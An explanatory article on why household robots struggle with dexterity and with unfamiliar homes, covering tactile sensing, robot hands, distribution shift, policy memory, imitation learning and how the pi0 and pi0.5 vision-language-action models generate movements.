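When a robot accelerates a mug of coffee sideways, the surface of the coffee tilts. At a fairly gentle acceleration of one metre per second squared, the coffee in a mug eight centimetres wide rises about four millimetres at one side, and sloshing can take it higher. The robot therefore has to limit how fast it starts and stops as well as hold the mug upright. Pouring is harder because the weight in the robot's hand changes throughout, and a spill is difficult to undo.

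Liquids also change the friction of the objects they touch. When a robot washes a greasy pan, the sponge gets heavier as it soaks up water and the pan gets less slippery as the grease comes off, so a grip that works at the start may not work by the end. Physical Intelligence's robots have still washed a greasy pan with a sponge and cleaned peanut butter off their own grippers, so robots can handle at least some wet and sticky objects.

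### Flat objects

A gripper has nothing to hold when a playing card lies flat on a table. People often press a fingertip on the card, slide it until one side hangs over the table's edge, and then pinch that side. This works only if the fingertip has a higher coefficient of friction against the card than the table does. Pressing harder doesn't help much, because it increases the friction on both sides of the card.

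Moving an object before lifting it adds a step that a factory arm seldom needs. It also relies on sliding, which many planning methods are designed to avoid. A robot can instead slide a thin fingernail under the object or use suction, but each works only on some surfaces. Suction, for example, works much better on a smooth plate than on a crumpled receipt.

### Objects hidden in clutter

Scientific American gives the example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag. A person can identify it by the feel of the fabric without taking anything out. A robot that relies on cameras may have to empty the bag. Even in an open drawer, pulling out a spatula can move the whisk on top of it, so the robot has to keep updating its plan.

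When asked in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* how robots could find keys in a pocket without touch, Holson called it a question "we don't know the answer to yet".

### How robots sense touch

Most tactile sensors turn a small change in shape into an electrical signal. In a capacitive sensor, a soft layer separates two sets of electrodes. Pressure brings the electrodes closer together and increases the charge they can store. Measuring this change across a grid of electrodes produces a map of pressure. An optical tactile sensor has a small camera inside the fingertip, behind a soft pad marked with dots. As an object presses and stretches the pad, the dots move, and software calculates the forces from their movement.

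Robots without fingertip sensors can estimate force from the electric current in a finger's motor, or from wrist sensors that measure slight bending in the metal. These methods are cheaper than fingertip sensors, but they give little information about where an object touches the finger.

Touch is especially useful for detecting slip. Suppose a sensor shows that a fingertip holding a glass is carrying 1.47 newtons of sideways force, and that the glass starts to slide when the pressing force falls to 9.8 newtons. The robot can then calculate that the friction coefficient, μ, is about 0.15 and tighten its grip. With a soft fingertip, the edge of the contact area often slips before the middle does, which gives an early warning. Touch can also guide the last few millimetres of a task such as inserting a plug. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force,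 notes that precise work requires correcting small misalignments during contact.

Human hands have far more sensors than most robot hands. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, cites a figure of about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations an object makes as it begins to slip. Brooks also describes a test from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

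Robots have been slow to gain a comparable sense of touch, partly because the hardware is poor. Holson describes touch sensors as more expensive, more delicate, and far less developed than cameras. They also have to sit on the part of the robot that gets the most wear.

### Grippers and jointed hands

The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, whose two straight fingers move together and apart. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s, and the German company Schunk now sells more than 1,000 versions. Suction cups are the other common choice. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for industrial work.

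One difficulty is fitting enough power into a finger. Small motors turn fast but weakly, so designers add gears that trade speed for force. But gears also make the motor harder to move by pushing on the finger. The motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a 100:1 ratio multiplies it by 10,000. Friction in the gears adds more resistance. A light touch on the fingertip may therefore never move the motor, in which case the robot cannot use the motor to measure the touch.

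In *CoorGrasp* (2026), researchers commanded the LEAP Hand, a jointed robot hand used in research, to loosen its grip gradually. The contact force stayed nearly constant and then dropped abruptly, possibly because of friction and play in its motors and gears. A robot with this problem could drop a glass while trying to hold it more gently.

1X showed a different design in July 2026. According to 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026), each hand has 25 degrees of freedom, 22 in the fingers and palm and three at the wrist. Motors in the forearm pull on tendons that run through the wrist to the fingers. The gear ratios are low, about 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger can turn its motor and the robot can measure the force. Sensors in the skin measure pressure, its location and sideways force, so the hand can detect slipping.

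*Interaction Dynamics for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that tendon systems add inertia, damping and other irregular effects that make fast finger control harder.

1X lists impressive demonstrations, including picking coins from a wallet, plugging in a USB-C charger and holding a wine glass, but gives no success rates. It argues that a two-finger gripper limits a robot to picking, placing and pushing, but Physical Intelligence's robots used simple grippers to turn a key and spread peanut butter. Those robots failed with the shirt sleeve and with peeling an orange, which suggests that some tasks do need a better hand. (They could peel the orange with a tool, but that broke Holson's rules.) Vargas (2026) reasonably concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that 1X's hardware is good but still needs reliable autonomy before it can do everyday chores.

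### Strength, wear and battery life

1X states that its fingertips can press with up to 45 newtons, well above the 9.8 needed for the wet glass. With a friction coefficient of 0.15, two such fingertips could hold at most about 1.4 kg. A heavy wet casserole dish would slip, so the robot would need to wrap its fingers around the handles or support the dish from below. Holding a 2 kg pan level by its handle, with the weight 25 centimetres from the wrist, takes about 4.9 newton-metres of turning force at the wrist, which is below the 17.75 limit that 1X gives.

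Wear is a bigger uncertainty. 1X reports that its wrist joints lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads. A robot that bent its wrist every five seconds for four hours a day would reach 2 million in just under two years. 1X has also run finger assemblies through millions of cycles and sealed the hands against water, but these are the company's own tests. In a home, the hands would also be exposed to crumbs, detergent and drawers that close on fingers, often on the same day.

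Neo runs for four hours on its 842 watt-hour battery, according to specifications published by the repair company iFixit. That works out to about 210 watts on average, though heavy lifting would presumably drain the battery faster. Six minutes of quick charging provides an hour of use, so four hours of use takes 24 minutes of charging. A household robot can recharge between chores, so battery life seems to be a smaller obstacle than dexterity.

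### Moravec's paradox

Computers played excellent chess long before robots could reliably pick up the pieces. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at intelligence tests or checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills at perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

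In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that when researchers connected reasoning programs to robot arms in the early 1970s, the best systems took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed the gap between reasoning and physical skill to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both well without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it.

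Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for computers and vice versa, is popular among roboticists. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, uses it to describe a widening gap between AI and robots, and says robots cannot match even a toddler's dexterity. But Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, and leaving these out makes it look as if there is a pattern. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved sharply in about 2012.

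Narayanan's objection is a convincing warning against using the paradox for forecasts, but robots still find it hard to handle objects such as a wet glass. Physical Intelligence attributes this difficulty to how little people have written about physical skills, which is easier to test than the evolutionary explanation. People don't need written instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, so a model trained on text from the web has little to learn from.

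### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

Several companies hope to fill that gap with video. Figure and Tesla, for example, planned to train humanoids on recordings of people doing tasks with their hands. Brooks argued in September 2025 that these efforts would not work. A video shows where the fingers go, but it doesn't record how hard they press or what they feel.

Brooks argues that networks learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data after engineers had put each kind of data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands using methods from telephone research, which had identified what a listener needs to hear. Supporters of video training expect robots to learn dexterity from data too, but no comparable technology exists to record, store and play back touch. Brooks also suspects that people follow a plan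 and use touch to modify it, whereas most robot policies map sensor readings directly to the next movement. He concluded that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

Three months later, Physical Intelligence published its results on Holson's challenges. Holson learned on a visit that the robots had no force sensors, even for the tasks with the key and the peanut butter. Cameras on their wrists recorded how the rubber fingers bent and how the bread gave way under the knife, and the policy could estimate the forces from these images. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. The robots completed 72% of the steps on average, but only about half of their attempts fully succeeded.

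These results weaken Brooks's broader claim that dexterity requires a rich sense of touch. They don't settle his dispute with Figure and Tesla, because Physical Intelligence trained its robots on recordings of people operating them. Unlike videos of human hands, these recordings contain the gripper's exact movements. They also contain only what operators could do with little or no sense of touch, so they may leave out the skills Brooks has in mind.

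One reader of his essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks answered that she could not reach into a bag and recognise the objects inside by feel, as many workers do. Another reader suggested that people struggle with numb fingers because they learned tasks using touch, and that a robot could learn the same tasks with other sensors. Brooks accepted that other sensors might work, and limited his objection to relying on ordinary cameras alone.

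Cameras now seem to be enough for many chores where the robot can clearly see the object and its own fingers. The case for touch remains strongest inside pockets and crowded cupboards, or when a wet glass starts to slip behind the robot's hand. Holson has since published harder tests. In one, from *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door together. The person walks forwards, so the robot has to open the door while holding its end of the table.

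## Why does a robot that works in one home fail in another?

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest, robot policies do housework in a simulator. One of the chores is to take a tray of bacon out of a fridge and cook it. The team that won in 2025 scored 0.757 on this chore, so its robot met about three-quarters of the goals on average. In 2026 the team entered a new policy that raised its average score on the previous year's 50 chores from 0.260 to 0.371, but its score on the bacon chore fell to zero.

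Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, traced part of a robot's failure at one chore to the height of a tray in the fridge. The robot's policy, the program that controls it, had learned the chore from 199 recordings of people operating the robot correctly, all with the tray at the same height. In seven of the ten tests in 2026, the tray was on a shelf about 41 centimetres lower. The shelf is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the policy also scored zero in the other three tests.

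A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a policy's training and those it encounters in use. For example, a person who finds the bacon on a lower shelf just bends further, but the robot had to crouch, reach in at another angle and recognise the tray from a new viewpoint, and no demonstration of the chore showed how.

### What differs between homes

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) separates changes in the input to a robot's control policy from changes in the movements the policy has to produce. Evening sun on a kitchen counter alters the colours and shadows in the robot's camera image, but the right movement stays the same. A lower shelf calls for a different movement, as can a chair in front of a drawer if it forces the robot to stand to one side and reach across. An unfamiliar pan may change both, because it looks different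 and may also be heavier or have a thicker handle.

Even a small change in camera angle can make a robot fail. Many policies learn a direct link between where an object appears in the picture and where the arm should go. If a camera one metre from a mug tilts by five degrees, the mug appears to move by about nine centimetres, which is more than its own width. A policy trained with only one camera position may then miss the mug.

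A nearly full dishwasher is harder for a robot to load than an empty one, where almost any slot will do. The robot has to find a free slot and lower a plate into it without knocking the dishes next to it. A rack with 20 slots has more than a million combinations of full and empty slots, so demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

A new home differs in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) therefore changed one factor at a time in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao et al., 2026) ran the same kind of test on six newer models. The table compares two VLAs from Physical Intelligence, π0 and its successor π0.5, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

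| What changed | Success of π0, from Fei and colleagues | Success of π0.5, from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 96.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% (−14.6) | 96.8% (+0.2) |
| Background | 78.5% (−15.7) | 95.8% (−0.7) |
| Object layout | 70.4% (−23.8) | 86.5% (−10.0) |
| Camera position | 15.8% (−78.4) | 70.6% (−25.9) |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% (−87.6) | 75.1% (−21.4) |

The newer model does much better, but its success still falls most when the camera or the arm's starting pose changes. The other models had the same weakness. Across all six, success averaged 95.4% under changed lighting but only 58.3% after the camera moved. This weakness was hard to see from the unchanged tasks, where all six scored between 96.5% and 98.1%. A different design, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), lost 1.6 points when the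 lighting changed and 78.8 when the camera moved.

Changes in lighting do so little harm partly because many robots have a second camera on the wrist, close to the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

Fei and colleagues tested two kinds of layout change. Adding extra objects to the table made little difference to several models, but moving the target object caused a sharp drop in performance. In another test, when the instruction changed from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, the models still tended to go for the soup. The researchers concluded that the models had memorised positions instead of learning what the objects were.

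These results probably exaggerate the problem for policies trained on more varied data, because LIBERO's training and test scenes are nearly identical apart from the deliberate changes. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a realistic simulator to test policies trained on recordings of real robots. On two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded 90% to 100% of the time under different lighting and 85% of the time when the outside camera moved. Success was only 60% when the wrist camera moved, but that camera is bolted to the robot and should shift only after a knock or a repair. Success was 95% when objects started up to 20 centimetres from their usual places and 62.5% when they started up to 30 centimetres away, perhaps because some were then awkward to reach.

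Tests on physical robots also suggest that the camera problem is less serious. *RoboArena* (2025), which compared policies on many real tasks, lists coping with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds among the policies' main strengths. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that, for one of Google DeepMind's policies, extra objects did the least harm, new backgrounds did more, and unfamiliar target objects did the most. If that ranking holds for household robots generally, a robot asked to pick up a pan would have more trouble with an unfamiliar pan than with unfamiliar wallpaper.

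Some policies do work in new homes. Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training, and *π0.5* (2025) reports that it consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. But these tasks are short and leave room for error. Success rates still drop a lot when the tasks are harder and several conditions change together. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, one policy's success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones.

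### Why long chores fail more often

Unloading ten dishes takes about 30 steps if the robot has to grasp, carry and put away each one. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n steps all succeed is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 93% |
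| 90% | 35% | 4% | 74% |

A modest difference between a new home and the homes a robot trained in can make it fail at a long chore. Suppose a chore has 30 steps, and a new kitchen lowers the robot's success rate on each step from 99% to 95%. The robot would then finish the chore about one time in five, down from about three in four. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.65% of steps.

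*SimVLA* (2026) tested a robot in simulated kitchens that were new to its policy. The robot had to put a mug in the sink and then a bowl, which meant driving to each object, picking it up and placing it. It succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts (38%), and the paper attributes this low rate to the extra opportunities for failure. If the two halves of the task were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a success rate of about 62% to produce that result.

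The last column of the table shows how much a second try could help. A step with a 5% failure rate fails twice in a row 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so with a second try each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole chore about 93%. This assumes the robot notices its failure, the failure does no damage, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first.

Those assumptions often fail in a kitchen. A robot can't retry a plate it has broken. If it grasps a mug by the rim at a bad angle, the grasp counts as a success, but the mug may not fit on the shelf two steps later, and retrying the placement won't help until the robot changes its grip. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many of their episodes. Skipping a step could also strand the robot, for instance in front of a closed fridge with both hands full. (Small errors can also carry a policy away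 from the situations in its demonstrations, a problem called drift.)

A retry may also repeat the original mistake. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) asked robots to pick up a chopstick from a table lower than any in that task's training data. The robots often misjudged the height, and a policy without memory had no record of its last attempt, so it could repeatedly miss in the same way. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time on the first try, half of the failures have a lasting cause like this, and a retry fixes the rest. Each step then succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the 30-step chore succeeds 47% of the time, about half the rate that independent retries would give.

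Failures may also cluster in particular homes, which an average success rate would hide. If a robot succeeds at 99.9% of steps in one home and 90.1% in another, its average is 95%, but it finishes the 30-step chore 97% of the time in the first home and 4% in the second.

### When one picture is not enough

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) compute each movement from the current camera images alone, so the movement can be wrong when it depends on something those images don't show. A clean cup beside the sink looks the same whether the robot has just washed it or someone has just taken it out of the cupboard. A pan full of soapy water looks the same whether or not the robot has scrubbed the back.

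In a test by Torne and colleagues, a robot watched a person hide an object in one of four drawers and then had to fetch it. A policy without memory opened the right drawer first 25% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. Policies also struggle with counting. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which tests policies on a physical robot, no model averaged more than 27% on any counting task that differed from its training.

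A robot has only a few hundred milliseconds to choose its next movements, too little time to process ten minutes of video from several cameras. Torne and colleagues therefore split the robot's memory in two. One part of the system keeps a short written summary of what the robot has done, such as putting a plate in the cabinet and picking up a bowl. It uses this summary to choose the next subtask and rewrites it as the work proceeds. The other part controls the arms and receives only recent images, covering at most 54 seconds in their experiments, which show details such as how the last grasp went wrong.

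Robots with this memory worked through kitchen chores lasting up to 15 minutes, and removing either half of the memory made the results worse. Without the recent images, for example, a robot could keep washing the same plate indefinitely. Replacing the summary with a plain list of every subtask attempted also made the results worse. People rarely fail when they record demonstrations, so the training data seldom listed "pick up bowl" three times in a row. When a robot failed twice and produced such a list, the list differed from most of those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. The summary avoids this by leaving out failed attempts.

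### Maps and progress estimates

Robots also need to remember where things are. *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SOMA, a system for handling objects outside the camera's view. If the robot cannot find the object it needs, it turns its head to scan the surroundings. Software identifies each object, estimates its 3D position and stores that with the object's appearance. It updates these entries from new views while the robot works, and the instruction determines which entries the policy uses.

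Li and colleagues compared SOMA with Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 model on five real tasks in which the target started out of sight. Both robots could turn their heads. On the first task, SOMA cut the average time to grasp the object from 58.0 to 32.3 seconds. Across the five tasks, the time fell by 41% to 60% and the number of grasp attempts by 40% to 57%. Memory can also raise success rates. *MemoryVLA* (2025) reports a gain of 26 percentage points over the best earlier model on long real-world tasks. However, SOMA's first scan relies on nothing moving, and a stored position becomes wrong if someone picks up the object while the robot is looking elsewhere.

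A progress estimate is a simpler kind of memory that tracks how far through a chore the robot is. Larchenko and colleagues divided each chore into two to nine stages, such as opening the microwave or putting the popcorn inside. Their policy repeatedly predicts the current stage from the camera images, and the program takes a vote over the predictions from roughly the last four seconds so that one misleading image cannot send the robot back to the start. The year before, they had divided each demonstration into equal slices of time, which matched the real steps poorly because people work at different speeds.

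On ten chores that the team reviewed in both years, failed episodes it blamed on doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7. (An episode with several causes counted partly towards each.) Better stages may explain only part of the drop, since the team also removed misleading footage from the ends of the demonstrations. A correct stage estimate also didn't guarantee the right action. When packing books, the policy sometimes reached for them before it had positioned the box.

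### Homes that keep changing

Factories largely prevent distribution shift by keeping conditions constant. If a camera slips, engineers treat it as a fault and put it back. A policy that works only in a narrow range of conditions can therefore stay useful for years.

The roboticist Siddharth Srivastava told ASME that every household differs, from its floor plan to the personal messes in its kitchen and bathroom. A household also changes from week to week as its occupants go about ordinary life. They put the bacon on the lower shelf because the upper one is full, leave a chair pulled out, or come home with a new pan. A mobile robot adds variation of its own, because each time it parks at the counter a few centimetres from its last position, every object appears in a slightly different place.

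Counter heights and fridge doors stay the same, so a robot could learn them once, when it arrives, and rely on them for years. Food, however, can change with every meal. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee, who develops robot arms that feed people with disabilities, points out that a robot may never have seen the dish in front of it. A person can work out how to eat an unfamiliar dish, but the robot has to judge its texture and hardness before it can pick up a piece.

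People in different homes can want the same chore done differently, so a robot could put every plate safely in the dishwasher rack and still fail. Kayt Sukel writes in the ASME article that her husband thinks nobody else can load a dishwasher properly, and that he would do it himself unless he could teach a robot his exact preferences.

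## How do neural networks learn household skills from demonstrations?

The Berkeley robot that folded towels in 2010 worked in stages. One program found the towel's corners in the camera images, a second planned how the arms would reach them, and a third turned the joints to move the grippers there. Many newer robots use a single neural network for all of this. Developers train it on recordings of people operating the robot to do the task, rather than writing rules for finding a corner or folding a shirt. The network learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images.

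### Where separate modules break down

Roboticists call the older design a modular pipeline because it has separate modules for perception, planning and control. When the robot picks up a mug, the perception module estimates where the mug is and which way its handle points. The planning module uses those estimates to search for a path that avoids collisions, and the control module moves the arm along it. If the robot misses, an engineer can check each module's output to find the one that went wrong, which is much harder with a single large network.

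Each module depends on the one before it, so if the perception module misses a drinking glass, the planner may route the arm straight through it. The modules also need a common description of the object, which is simple for a mug but not for a crumpled shirt. The Berkeley team avoided this problem by having its robot look for corners, which works for towels but not socks, so other laundry would have needed more programming. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), names the brittleness of modular pipelines as a reason researchers moved to VLAs.

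Modular methods still do well at narrow skills. *π0.5* acknowledges that systems that predict where to grasp an object, or plan with a model of the task, have worked even in homes that were new to the robot. But a program that predicts grasps is little help with wiping a spill or straightening a blanket, so a household robot built this way would need new modules for many of its chores.

### Copying recorded actions

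Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. An operator usually makes the demonstrations by teleoperating the robot, while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's commands. At 50 commands a second, a 30-second demonstration gives 1,500 examples, each pairing the sensor readings at one moment with the operator's command.

A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the operator's action. The simplest choice is the squared error:

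L(θ) = average of (π_θ(o) − a)²

The observation o contains the camera images and joint positions, a is the operator's action, and π_θ(o) is the network's action. θ stands for the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the operator turned a joint by 2 degrees and the network outputs 1.5, this example adds the squared error, 0.25, to the loss. A computer changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with other examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

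Squared error works badly when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a sponge. Half the operators steer two centimetres left of the cup's centre and half steer two centimetres right. Always going left or always going right gives an average loss of 8, but going straight ahead gives only 4, so the policy learns to hit the cup.

VLAs therefore usually learn how probable each action is. In the notation of *π0.5*, training tries to maximise

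E[log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_t, ℓ)]

where ℓ is the instruction, E means the average over the demonstrations, and a_{t:t+H} is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the policy predicts in one go. The value rises as the network assigns more probability to what the operators did. A network can score well by giving left and right an equal chance and the middle almost none.

### How small errors add up

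Even a policy that copies its demonstrations closely makes small errors. Suppose a gripper reaching for a plate ends up a centimetre further left than it ever was in training. The camera images are now slightly unfamiliar, so the next movement is likely to be a little worse, which makes the images even less familiar. This distribution shift, which the policy causes by its own actions, is called drift.

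In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University calculated how much harm drift can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and the policy errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case it never recovers from its first error, so every later step goes wrong too. An error on the first step then spoils T steps, an error on the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

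ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which Ross and Bagnell's bound rounds up to εT². The important part is the square. A robot that makes 50 movements a second for a minute takes 3,000 steps. With one error in 10,000 steps, the worst case spoils 450 steps, or 15% of the minute. Over two minutes it spoils 1,800 steps, or 30%. If the policy recovered immediately after each error, it would lose an average of only 0.3 steps a minute however long it worked.

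In most chores, mistakes do less harm than in the worst case. A gripper that drifts on its way to a plate can often still reach it, but it cannot recover from knocking the plate off the counter.

Action chunks reduce drift by reducing the number of decisions. With chunks of 25 movements, the robot in the example makes 120 decisions a minute instead of 3,000. The improvement isn't automatic, because a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single movement. If chunks went wrong 25 times as often, the worst case would still spoil about 15% of the minute.

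Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford and other universities tested chunks in 2023 on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Average success rose from 1% with single movements to 44% with chunks of 100 movements. One reason chunks help is that operators pause during demonstrations. An image from the middle of a pause looks the same whether or not the operator is about to move, so a policy that chooses one movement at a time can get stuck there, while a chunk can carry it past the pause.

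The other remedy is to show the policy how to recover. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small network to steer a van from the example of a human driver, who rarely strayed from the middle of the lane and so gave few examples of recovering. He later used software to alter the camera images so that the van appeared to have drifted to one side, and paired them with the steering needed to return to the middle.

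Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a more general method, DAgger, in 2011. The policy runs, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the policy. Under certain assumptions, the harm from errors then grows in proportion to T instead of T². People find it awkward to write down the correct angles for 14 joints by looking at a picture, so with robot arms an operator more often takes over when something goes wrong, and the developers train the policy on the recorded correction.

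Companies often use a looser version of this method. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers working on very different jobs collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot, and used its failures to decide what to record next. For example, one robot had trouble with an inside-out garment, and another couldn't keep an ingredient in a scoop.

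### Inside a vision-language-action model

VLAs rose to prominence in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large image and text model it had trained to output robot actions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's importance to that of GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

RT-2 treated movements like words. It divided each range of motion into numbered intervals and output the numbers one after another. This method could use a language model almost unchanged, but it was slow and coarse. If a joint's 180-degree range has 256 intervals, each interval moves the end of a 70-centimetre arm by nearly nine millimetres.

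*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, used in Physical Intelligence's first general model. The model receives an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink", along with two or three camera images and the current angles of the robot's joints. It cuts each image into small patches and converts each patch and each piece of text into a list of numbers called a token.

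The tokens go into PaliGemma, a Google network with 3 billion parameters, already trained on images and text from the web. PaliGemma compares the tokens with one another in many layers, so its representation of one patch can combine the shape of a handle with the word "mug". A robot policy trained from scratch would have to learn what mugs look like from robot recordings alone.

A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the movements. It has 300 million parameters and takes in the joint angles and PaliGemma's intermediate results. It outputs a chunk of 50 movements, each made up of 18 numbers, which is enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For a robot with fewer moving parts, the model fills the unused places with zeros, so one network can control several types of robot.

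On a consumer graphics card, processing three camera images takes 14 milliseconds, PaliGemma's main calculation takes 32, and the action expert takes 27, for a total of 73. The action expert runs ten times in those 27 milliseconds. Running PaliGemma ten times would take 320 milliseconds, which is a good reason to use a smaller network for the repeated step.

Most of the robots carry out 25 of the 50 movements, which takes half a second, before the model receives new images. If a glass slips from the gripper at the start of that half second, it can fall more than a metre before the model receives another image.

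### From random noise to a movement

The action expert produces its chunk by flow matching, which is also used to generate images and video. It starts with random numbers and moves them in small steps towards a plausible action. This lets the policy choose one of several good actions instead of averaging them. Because the numbers can take any value, movements are also smoother than when the policy picks from numbered intervals.

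In training, a computer takes a recorded action a and a random number ε (unrelated to the error rate above), and blends them:

a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa

The value of τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded action. If the noise is −1, the action is 2 and τ is 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.25. The network receives the blend, τ and the robot's observation, and has to predict the direction from noise to action:

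a − ε = 2 − (−1) = 3

The loss is the squared error of that prediction. (Black and colleagues print the direction with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit their own rule for the steps. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, use the same method and print it consistently.)

When the robot is working, no recorded action is available. The model draws a new random number, asks the network for a direction, moves a tenth of the way, and repeats this ten times. If 2 is the only sensible action, a well-trained network always predicts a direction of 3, and each step adds 0.3:

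−1 → −0.7 → −0.4 → −0.1 → 0.2 → 0.5 → 0.8 → 1.1 → 1.4 → 1.7 → 2

When the demonstrations disagree, as they did about the cup, the predicted direction can change along the way. If −2 and 2 are equally common, the noise value −1 could be paired with either, so its direction could be −1 or 3. The best prediction at first is the average, 1, which moves the value towards the middle. As the noise fades, a value below zero becomes much more likely to have come from −2, and the predicted direction reverses.

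| Steps taken | Only 2 in the demonstrations | Both −2 and 2 in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.85 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.96 |
| 6 | 0.8 | −1.30 |
| 8 | 1.4 | −1.65 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 |

Starting from 1 instead of −1 would have led to 2, so the random starting point decides which side of the cup the gripper passes. π0 applies this process to all 900 numbers in a chunk at once, which keeps the 50 movements consistent with one another.

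Black and colleagues trained the network more often on actions blended with a lot of noise. They reasoned that camera images narrow down the right action much more than a caption narrows down a picture, so the hard part is working out roughly what to do from the observation alone.

### Teaching π0 to recover

Physical Intelligence trained π0 in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned from public datasets and about 10,000 hours of the company's own recordings, which covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. In the second stage, often called fine-tuning, it learned one job from carefully chosen demonstrations. Simple jobs needed about five hours of recordings and the hardest needed 100 or more.

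Good operators seldom make mistakes, so a policy trained only on their best work has few examples of recovering from one, such as picking up a dropped shirt. The broader recordings include more corrections but are less polished, and a robot trained only to copy them would be clumsy. Black and colleagues combined the two so that the robot would work fluently and still be able to recover from mistakes.

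The combination did best overall on a set of long tasks that included folding laundry, clearing a table and packing eggs. The fine-tuned model earned more than half the available points on every task. That was impressive in 2024, given that some tasks took up to 20 minutes, but a person would still have to do much of the work when a robot earns only half the points.

### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

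Physical Intelligence designed π0.5 (2025) to work in homes it had never been in. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces a one-second chunk of movements for that task. The same model does both steps, and the movements go straight to simple motor controllers, with no separate path planner or collision check.

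The most relevant training data came from roughly 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage. Other examples came from robot arms fixed in place, which are lighter than mobile robots and so easier to take to many homes. Physical Intelligence added laboratory recordings from several types of robot, and web images with captions, questions and object locations. People also labelled the smaller tasks within long recordings. In the second stage, people coached a robot through chores by telling it what to do next.

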